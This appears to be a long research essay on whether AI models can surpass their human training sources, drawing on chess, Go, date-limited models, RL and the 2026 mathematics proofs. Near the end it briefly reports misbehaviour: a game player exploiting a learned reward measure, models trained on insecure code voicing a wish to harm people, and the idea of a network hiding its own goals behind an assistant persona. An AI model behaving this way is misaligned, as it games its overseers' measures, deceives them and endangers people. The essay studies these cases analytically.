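A higher score after a push can mean that the model has gone beyond its data, or only that it has stopped performing below its best. Comparing the new output with the model's usual output can't distinguish the two. It is better to compare it with the best of many ordinary outputs from the same model, chosen with the same ranking method, and with the best example in all the model's training data. The movie reviews fail the second comparison because T5's training data includes its pretraining data. The second comparison is also hard to apply to the preference-trained models, since nobody knows what the best work in their pretraining text is.

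The protein designs and the Atari players surpassed the best examples in their task-specific training data. GENhance generated 250,000 candidates and selected from them using a learned ranking, and the Atari players had millions of frames of practice, so neither result came from requesting a higher score from a model that only imitates.

Chess would allow a direct test of whether a model can imitate players stronger than any in its training data. Developers could train a model like Allie only on games by players rated up to 1500, then ask it to play at 1500 and at 1800. The model should always choose its most probable move at both settings, because a low temperature can make a model play better than the players it learned from even without a request for a higher rating, as it did for ChessFormer 1000. If the 1800 setting still won more games, extending the trend beyond the data would have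 improved the model's play.

The gain might be small. A model trained on players below 1500 would probably learn most easily that better players blunder less, but choosing the most probable move already removes many blunders. Without search, Allie fell short of high ratings even though its training data included them. Researchers could test whether the model had learned more than how to avoid blunders by giving both versions puzzles that almost no player rated below 1500 solves.

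## What a larger model gains from the same human text

Developers can also train a larger network on the same human text. A larger network usually makes smaller prediction errors, which could help it simulate capable people in three ways. It could match the performance of the best people in its data, simulate rare people more accurately, or simulate people more capable than anyone in the data.

Karvonen's two chess networks learned from the same games, and the one with twice as many parameters was nearly 150 Elo points stronger. This brought it closer to the human players in its data, but it still played worse than their average, so it was far below any limit their skill might set.

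Splitting the pretraining loss into two parts shows what size can improve. If $p(y)$ is the real frequency of each next token after some text and $q(y)$ is the model's probability for it, the average loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) + \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The first sum on the right measures how unpredictable the text is, which no model can change. The second measures the model's error and falls to zero when $q$ equals $p$. A larger network can reduce this error, bringing the model closer to the mixture of people who wrote the text. But even a perfect copy of equally common sources scores only their average at temperature 1, so passing the ceiling requires something else, such as a low temperature or the ability to combine what different people know. Size doesn't reliably provide that ability. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, a network six times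 as large was no better at combining facts.

Rare people are probably among the last things language models learn to predict well as they get larger. Suppose exceptional mathematicians wrote one in every 100,000 training tokens, and modelling them better would reduce the loss on each of those tokens by half a bit. The average loss would fall by only 0.000005 bits. Reducing the loss on every token by a thousandth of a bit would lower the average 200 times as much, so a small model does better to use its limited capacity on common text, while a larger one has enough capacity to model the mathematicians too.

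### Simulating groups of people

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, measured how accurately 45 models predict people's answers. They combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and factual questions, with participants from more than 130 countries. Each prompt describes a group of people, and the model predicts what share of them chose each option. If $P$ is the real distribution of answers, $Q$ is the model's prediction and $U$ is an equal split among the options, the score is

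$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right).$$

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Suppose 70% of a group answered yes and 30% answered no. An equal split is 0.20 away from the real answers, and a prediction of 58% yes is 0.12 away, so the prediction scores 40. In practice, the denominator is an average over each dataset, because it would otherwise be zero for any question on which people split evenly.

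The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, so it closed about two-fifths of the gap between an equal split and the real answers. Ten models scored below zero, meaning they were less accurate than an equal split. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Scores rose roughly log-linearly with model size, so each doubling of parameters added a similar number of points. The October 2025 version of *SimBench* suggested that further scaling might produce highly accurate simulators. The published version stresses diminishing returns, since each doubling requires more compute than the last. The gain per doubling may also shrink at larger sizes. Post-trained Qwen2.5 models gained about 10 points per doubling between 3 and 32 billion parameters, but only about 3 between 32 and 72 billion.

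More computation per answer made almost no difference. A reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 40.80 to 39.46, and greater reasoning effort raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.77 to 28.99. Hu, Baumann and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes a model deliberate more rationally than the people it simulates, who often answer by rules of thumb. Reasoning can help a model solve a puzzle but make it worse at predicting how other people would answer.

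Post-training improved predictions on questions where most people agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and base models did better where opinion was most divided. This could also matter for simulating exceptional people, because training a model to favour one good answer may make unusual answers less likely.

Across eight models, the *SimBench* score had a correlation of 0.939 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but only 0.48 with a test of advanced mathematics. The lower figure is very uncertain because there were only eight models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.89. The higher figure is less uncertain, but it may only mean that larger and better-trained models do well on both *SimBench* and MMLU-Pro.

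*SimBench* measures how well a model predicts the answers of groups of ordinary people. If 60% of a group got a factual question wrong, the model has to predict that 60%, and giving the right answer with certainty would lower its score. Chatbots make the same kind of mistake when they imitate struggling students poorly. None of the groups consists of exceptional people, and the questions are multiple choice, so a high score wouldn't show that a model could write a great mathematician's next proof.

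Results for narrower groups are somewhat more relevant. When a prompt specified one characteristic, such as age or religion, the five leading models' scores fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average. Scores fell by almost 10 points when the prompt specified how religious people were, and by about 1 when it specified gender. Hu, Baumann and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which groups differed, so the usual drop may be smaller. Still, these groups were large enough to survey. Someone with a rare ability belongs to a much smaller group, with less text to learn from and usually no survey to check the simulation against.

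### Removing a discovery from the training data

It is hard to show that a current model has gone beyond its sources, because its training data covers most of what people know. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms and asks models to solve them. But a model that has read about a discovery many times might still recognize the reworded version.

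A cleaner test is to train a model only on text from before a discovery. The training text then doesn't contain the answer, but researchers know it and can check the model's work. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known version. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*, he suggested at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 testing whether a model with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said that finding the right question and hypothesis is much harder than solving a problem someone has already stated, and that existing AI systems clearly couldn't do it.

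*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes the test in more detail and cites a project called Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt. Researchers would give the model observations from before relativity, along with requirements for consistency, and see whether it invents principles like Einstein's. They could also invent artificial worlds with hidden laws that no text could reveal. The paper argues that if models passed such tests but made no comparable discoveries in the real world, the remaining laws of physics might be too complex to find or impossible to test.

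If a model trained on text with a 1911 cutoff produced general relativity, that would show that a model can produce knowledge that none of its sources had. But it wouldn't require simulating a person more capable than Einstein. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907, so one of the theory's main foundations would already be in the data. The model could succeed by simulating Einstein, or someone equally capable, working for four more years.

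In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind gives a reason to expect failure, arguing that language models can find patterns and are quickly mastering deduction but can't invent a new kind of explanation. In The Decoder's account of the argument, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, models learn by reducing the difference between their predictions and what they observe, and in Einstein's time Newton's theory had almost no errors to reduce. The known exception was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which some astronomers attributed to an unseen planet called Vulcan. A model trained to fit the data would probably have added the planet too. Zahavy accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions.

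But Einstein also had a theoretical reason to look for a new theory of gravity. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly, while special relativity, published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light. A model trained on text up to 1911 could learn both claims and notice the conflict without any new observations. Zahavy's argument is therefore stronger against a model that only fits measurements than against one that can look for contradictions in what it has read. The test would show whether imitation alone would lead a model to resolve the contradiction.

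### Keeping later text out

One sentence about curved spacetime in the training data could spoil the test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They used a classifier to filter out text with anachronistic phrases, but the model still knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later text can get into the data because old books can contain modern introductions and footnotes, and some modern documents have the wrong date.

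Post-training can also leak modern ideas into a model. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but later used Claude models to grade talkie's answers and to converse with it for further training. After training with such grades, an earlier version of talkie answered in listicles.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used stricter controls for TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. In post-training, every answer could use only words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Claude wrote questions for the first thousand answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge.

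Luo and colleagues looked for leaks by asking models about 1,744 historical events. The table shows how often each model added correct information about events before and after its cutoff, whether or not it gave the right year.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Earlier events | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger post-training set | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
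| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

A low leak rate is weak evidence of clean data when a model can recall little of anything. TypewriterLM described fewer later events than talkie, but its rate relative to its knowledge of earlier events was higher, at about 3% compared with 2%. These rates come from only seven to nine answers per model, so the difference could be due to chance. When Luo and colleagues also required the right year, TypewriterLM's rate fell to 0.1%, or one answer out of 1,168.

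They traced two of its leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a cataloguing problem. The library dated some journals by the year they began, so volumes published decades later passed the filter. Luo and colleagues expect leaks to become a bigger problem as models grow. A larger training set is more likely to include later text by mistake, and a larger model is more likely to remember a passage it saw only once.

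### What the date-limited models can do

Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on text from before digital computers could learn to program. The models saw a few Python functions in the prompt and had 100 attempts at each new problem. Larger models did better, but the gains came slowly, and the models stayed far behind models of the same design trained on the web. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For example, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, a model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues also ask whether a model like talkie could discover general relativity, but they don't test this.

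This is a real, if small, example of a model using an idea in a field that none of its sources knew. But someone from 1930 who was good at puzzles could probably have made the same change, so it doesn't show that the model is more capable than anyone in its training data.

Levine and colleagues also measured how improbable short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were under talkie. Improbability rose for events after the cutoff, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This measure reflects talkie's estimate of how likely each description is to appear in text from before 1931, which may differ from the best forecast the model could produce from what it has learned.

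A failure to derive general relativity would mean little for models this weak. On the harder part of a set of school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either, scored 51.6%. Modern wording is part of the difficulty. On a separate test of everyday common sense, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% when Luo and colleagues had the questions rewritten in older prose.

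Larger models would need more old text, and the supply is limited. Most of it comes from scanned pages with many transcription errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human-transcribed text. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Much of the important physics may still be missing, because talkie and TypewriterLM learned mainly from English text and Einstein published in German.

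Larger modern models know far more about the past, but they can't provide a clean test of whether a simulated historical figure could make a later discovery. In *Chronologic* (2026), the talkie base model was the best at assigning high probabilities to authentic historical answers. On questions about what people in the past knew, however, talkie's two versions scored 20% and 23%, while Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 94% and 98%. Someone who wants a convincing physicist from 1911 might do better with one of the modern models, but if that model produced general relativity, it would probably be reproducing it from its training data.

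### When the training data includes work by AI

The most capable source in a model's training data may no longer be a person if the model is trained on today's internet. This has long been true in chess, where engines play the best games, and it is becoming true in parts of mathematics. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that used the proof-checking software Lean to solve nine of Erdős's open problems, two of which had been open for 56 years. Once such proofs are public, developers can train later models on them.

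The ability ceiling then rises, because it depends on the best source in the training data, whether human or AI. Suppose the best mathematician can solve 10% of a set of problems and an AI system can solve 40%. If a later model learns from the writing of both and solves 35%, it does far better than any person but is still below the 40% ceiling. It may have learned to answer as the AI system would, which is skill selection. This would look like extrapolation to someone who compares the model only with people.

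The difference hardly matters to a user who only needs a proof. Imitation can now produce work above the human level in any field where AI systems have published enough such work. But this result doesn't support Sutskever's argument for extrapolating from ordinary people's writing, because some of the training text came from a more capable source.

A model can learn from an AI's work even if its training data includes nothing an AI wrote. Chess players study engine games and then play the engines' moves in their own games, so removing engine games from the data doesn't remove everything the engines discovered. Developers also train models on other models' outputs. Levine and colleagues point out that today's models are all closely related because they learned from the web, either directly or through text that another model generated. If several of them solve the same new problem, they may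 have learned the method from a common source.

A more recent cutoff could avoid some of these problems. Luo and colleagues mention families of models for financial research with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Researchers could train a much larger model on text up to 2021 and ask it to prove theorems that people or AI systems have proved since. That text would include far more writing than survives from before 1913, and very little advanced mathematics by AI. The model's post-training would need controls like TypewriterLM's, because a newer model that wrote or graded the examples could pass on methods discovered after the cutoff.

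## Training on results instead of on people

In most of the methods described so far, a model learns to write what people would write, and something else, such as a low temperature or a higher requested rating, has to make its output better than theirs. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model writes an answer, an automatic test accepts or rejects it, and training makes accepted answers more probable, whether or not a person would have written them. The test may run a program on sample inputs, compare a number with an answer key, or use proof-checking software such as Lean to verify every step of a proof.

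Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Training tries to maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

The test of transcendence used the same kind of average reward, but only to measure a model after imitation had finished. Here, increasing that reward is the goal of training. The formula includes no human source, so in principle human ability doesn't limit how capable the model can become.

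In practice, the model has to find accepted answers before training can favour them. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same problem and compares each one's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive $A_i$ and lowers the probability of those with a negative $A_i$. If two of eight answers pass, each pass gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, none is better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model can therefore improve on problems it already solves occasionally, but it can learn to solve much harder ones only if practice on easier problems first gets it to solve them occasionally.

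### Go with and without human games

An early demonstration came from the board game Go. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a network on about 30 million positions from human games, and it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. They then had versions of the network play each other and rewarded winning. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate people. Their full system, AlphaGo, combined these networks with search and defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In the second game it played a move that had a probability of about one in 10,000 under its model of human play, so sampling from that model at a low temperature would almost certainly not have produced it.

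AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. Its network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search used both to look ahead and choose better moves. The network then learned to match the search's choices and the final result, so it was imitating an improved version of its own play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. The researchers also trained the same kind of network on human games for comparison, and it predicted human moves better but played Go worse.

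Language models can't easily start from nothing in this way. Every game of Go has a winner, so even two players who move at random produce something to learn from, but random text almost never proves a theorem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of generating one particular 100-token proof at random is about one in $10^{470}$. Pretraining on human text makes correct answers common enough that some of a model's attempts pass a test, so researchers disagree about how much the later training adds.

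### Whether the training adds ability or only surfaces it

Much of the disagreement is about a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

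| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems. With nine or more attempts, the base model scores higher.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly every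 problem that the trained models could, and they gave fairly high probabilities to the trained models' reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, did extend what it could solve.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked some of the base models' reasoning by hand and found correct solutions to very hard problems. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass the tests. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used another language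 model to grade the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even with many attempts. Some of the base models' advantage in mathematics therefore came from right answers with wrong reasoning, though this explains the programming results less well.

The way developers run the training can also keep a model close to its starting point. Many versions subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_0$, usually the model as it was before training. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible outcome is

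$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. That raises a probability of one in 1,000 to 96%, but a probability of one in a billion to only 0.002%. A second round of training, with the trained model as the new reference, could raise that 0.002% to 33%. These figures are a best case, because a model would almost never produce a one-in-a-billion answer for the test to accept.

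*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA, used such resets while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer. The training took more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, the trained model's score over many attempts stayed the same or fell. This helps reconcile the results with those of Yue and colleagues, who mostly tested subjects that base models already know well. The starting model in *ProRL* had also learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so the baseline wasn't a model trained only on human text.

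Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a cleaner test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught a model each one separately. They then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train the model to work out the result of applying one function to the output of another. The model became better at chains of functions longer than any it had been trained on. Neither training on single functions nor fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems had this effect. On the longer chains, the trained model's lead grew as the number of attempts increased, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues saw.

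The model gained a reusable way to combine functions it had already learned, something models trained by imitation often fail to learn. This is a new ability in the ordinary sense, since the model couldn't do the longer chains before. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can teach the model an entirely new function.

### Why long problems change the dispute

The longer a solution is, the harder it is to distinguish adding ability from surfacing it. Suppose a proof needs 200 correct steps. A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time. The base model could already do every step, and with a large enough $k$ it would produce the whole proof, but nobody could run that many attempts. Byrnes makes a similar point about shorter odds with an illustration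 in which imitation supplies most of the powers of ten and reinforcement learning most of the percentage points.

Reinforcement learning can succeed on a long problem by making familiar steps more reliable, unless the solution contains a step to which the base model gives almost no probability. The model then has to learn that step, perhaps by practising on related problems or by trying many variations and keeping what works. The tests from 2025 mostly used competition problems with solutions of about a page, so they provide little evidence about research problems whose solutions take hundreds of pages.

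### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, models began to solve such problems in large numbers. In August, OpenAI reported that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had solved ten open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 in tokens at the public prices of an existing model. People then turned the arguments into manuscripts with the same model's help. In September, OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

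On October 6, OpenAI published solutions to 372 long-standing problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its agents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that each solution took, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by the company's public models. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that one model produced the results, mostly from a single prompt. The prompt told the model to resolve each problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open. Earlier experiments used prompts that described an expert author or announced that somebody had already found a proof, whereas this prompt gave an instruction to a model that developers had trained to follow instructions.

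One of the few problems that took more than this prompt was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is that all zeros of a function closely linked to the prime numbers, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one vertical line, where the real part of the input is 1/2. Mathematicians could previously rule out zeros only in a region to the right of this line that became thinner higher up. OpenAI's proof rules them out in a strip of constant width. Human experts have since worked through the argument, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes a mathematician who called its implications "staggering".

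Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis in November, along with the generalized hypothesis, which extends the statement to a wider family of functions. Singal (2026) recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that they released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed a day later that it was correct. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Jonathan Keating says he had never expected to see the quasi-Riemann proof in his lifetime, and calls the full result several orders of magnitude more shocking.

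According to Alpöge's announcement, reproduced by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different arguments that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then went far ahead of him. The proof descends from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on an easier version of the hypothesis. That method counts how many times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed that the chain's length should grow as the square root of the length of the sum being estimated, a suggestion Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

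Terence Tao said in a March interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Alpöge's description sounds more like a new connection, and a person suggested part of it. It still goes well beyond what Tao had seen in most AI solutions to Erdős's problems, which paired an obscure technique with a known result. Five weeks before the announcement, Tao had said the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a possible date.

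Two more results followed in early December. Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (where a vector can need infinitely many coordinates) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. In the standard version, the space is separable and complex, and the paper constructs an operator with no such subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an article in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

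Two days later, OpenAI's internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere must also match it smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers and a Lean proof that one such space does not match the sphere smoothly. The papers also claim that infinitely many of these exotic spheres exist.

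A count shows the overall pace better than famous examples do. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying huge numbers of cases, made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

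### What these proofs say about the ceiling

On a test of OpenAI's 4,000 open problems, every person in the training data scores zero and the model scores about 9%, so the model passes the test of transcendence. But a test of problems that everyone has failed is bound to favour a newcomer. Some of the problems may have stayed open because few people had tried them, though that doesn't explain the Riemann hypothesis, which the best mathematicians had attempted for 167 years, or the other famous problems on the list. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had also drafted a 900-page argument for the Riemann hypothesis, which still had gaps when Alpöge and Claude finished theirs. He may therefore have been fairly close to solving that problem, but no single person was close to solving dozens of them.

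Reinforcement learning's contribution is harder to determine. OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models, and public accounts describe their use in far more detail than their training. A stronger base model, better post-training and more computation per problem could each have played a part. OpenAI has published the model's reasoning for only ten of its October problems and hasn't listed the ones the model failed to solve. A direct test would give the same problems to the base version of the same model, with the same amount of computation and Lean to check the results. If the base version solved as many, the training would have reduced the computation needed to find solutions without enabling the model to find new ones.

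The result would help show where the ability came from. If the base version succeeded, Sutskever would have been largely right that ordinary people's writing contains the material for better work than any of them could do, even though the model needed a checker to find it. If the base version failed completely, training on results would have added something the writing lacked.

### Work that no test can grade

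Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of its author's reputation. thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Understanding AI, however, raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, and that models might still struggle to plan a wedding.

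There is some evidence that models judge research proposals less well than people do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for a coin toss. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score 60% or more about once in 30 tries, so even the best model's result is only moderately good evidence of any skill.

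The experts' labels are also imperfect. If each expert picked the better proposal 87% of the time and their mistakes were independent, two experts would agree on about 77% of pairs, and a flawless judge would match a single expert's label only 87% of the time. Some disagreement with the experts could therefore reflect good judgement. But this is unlikely to explain scores near 50%, because even a judge much better than the experts should agree with them most of the time.

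When no automatic test exists, developers can train a second model to imitate human judgements and use its scores as the reward. Human ability can then become a limit again, because once a model's work is too good or too unusual for the second model to assess, a higher score no longer means better work. The player that learned to prolong games of Pong exploited a learned measure of quality in this way.

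Even in mathematics, a test covers only part of what people value. Lean accepted the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis because it checks whether a proof is valid, regardless of length. Alpöge said that his code was full of garbage, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut the proof to 300,000 lines, and with extreme compression to 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. The article also raises a concern about the supply of new conjectures. Mathematicians used to learn which questions were worth asking by struggling with old ones, and no checker can give a model feedback on whether a question is worth asking.

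Hindustan Times reports that 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a related complaint in an open letter after the Navier-Stokes result. They warned that AI companies could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues also signed. The signatories were concerned with how companies use open problems and didn't dispute that the models can solve them. People can recognize when work meets the letter's standards, but nobody has turned those standards into an automatic test.

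In some sciences, testing an answer is slow. Defector contrasts mathematics with physics, where only an experiment can decide between two consistent theories, and mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure on one of the hardest problems in physics is weak evidence, but the general contrast is sounder, because a model can check millions of proofs in the time a laboratory takes to run one experiment. Fast tests exist for only part of what a very able person does, so reinforcement learning may produce a model that surpasses everyone at proofs while its judgement about research stays closer to what it learned from people.

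### Whether the result is still a character

AlphaGo Zero never learned from people, so nobody would call it a simulated person. Claude and OpenAI's models are harder to classify, because their training began with human text and they still answer in the voice of an assistant.

Marks and colleagues argue that such an assistant is best understood as a character. Under their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, called the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is. If developers reward the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, the model becomes more like a character who would answer $x$ with $y$. This resembles how a chess model infers a player's strength from the moves, except that the inference changes the model's parameters and so lasts beyond one game.

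The account explains some otherwise strange results. A model trained to write insecure code can begin to express a wish to harm people, because a programmer who secretly plants vulnerabilities is more likely to be malicious. The effect largely disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since writing it on request isn't a sign of bad character. Training on archaic names for birds can lead a model to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Models also represent the Assistant with many of the same internal features they use for characters in stories. For example, activating a feature that responds to sarcastic people in ordinary text makes the Assistant sarcastic.

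These results concern manner, values and beliefs much more than ability. They are consistent with a character that has human traits and superhuman mathematical ability, much as a novelist with a calculator could write a character who never makes an arithmetic mistake. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe two extremes. In one, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. In the other, it works like an operating system running a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated character. They also ask how the answer might change as training changes. They would count behaviour very unlike that of any person or fictional character as evidence against their account.

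The Riemann proof could be evidence for either side. Singal describes it as alien-seeming, and its first version was far too long for anyone to read. But the main argument extends a method that a person invented and uses concepts from human number theory, and leading mathematicians are beginning to understand it. Even though the proof is unfamiliar, a patient human-like character with much more time and accuracy might have written it.

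### Bostock's argument that training favours inhuman reasoning

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (Bostock, 2026) accepts the persona selection model as roughly true of current models but argues that it will stop being true as reinforcement learning takes them towards superintelligence. The essay compares a network to a market in which many small prediction rules bet on the next token and gain or lose influence depending on how well they predict. By the end of pretraining, the most influential rules describe how people write. A few examples are then enough to make a model helpful, because the network already contains rules for helpful people and for rude ones, and post-training only has to shift influence between them.

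In reinforcement learning on long reasoning, the model samples several chains of thought, and training strengthens the rules behind the successes and weakens the rules behind the failures. At first, the useful rules may be simple, such as rules for proposing an answer, writing "wait" and trying another, and picking the better of the two. A character can still influence which plans the model proposes and chooses. In Bostock's example, a robot is fetching coffee and a baby is in the way. A friendly character wouldn't propose kicking the baby, and wouldn't choose that plan if it came up. With more training, the reasoning may come to resemble an efficient search over many possibilities and use concepts that no author in the training data had.

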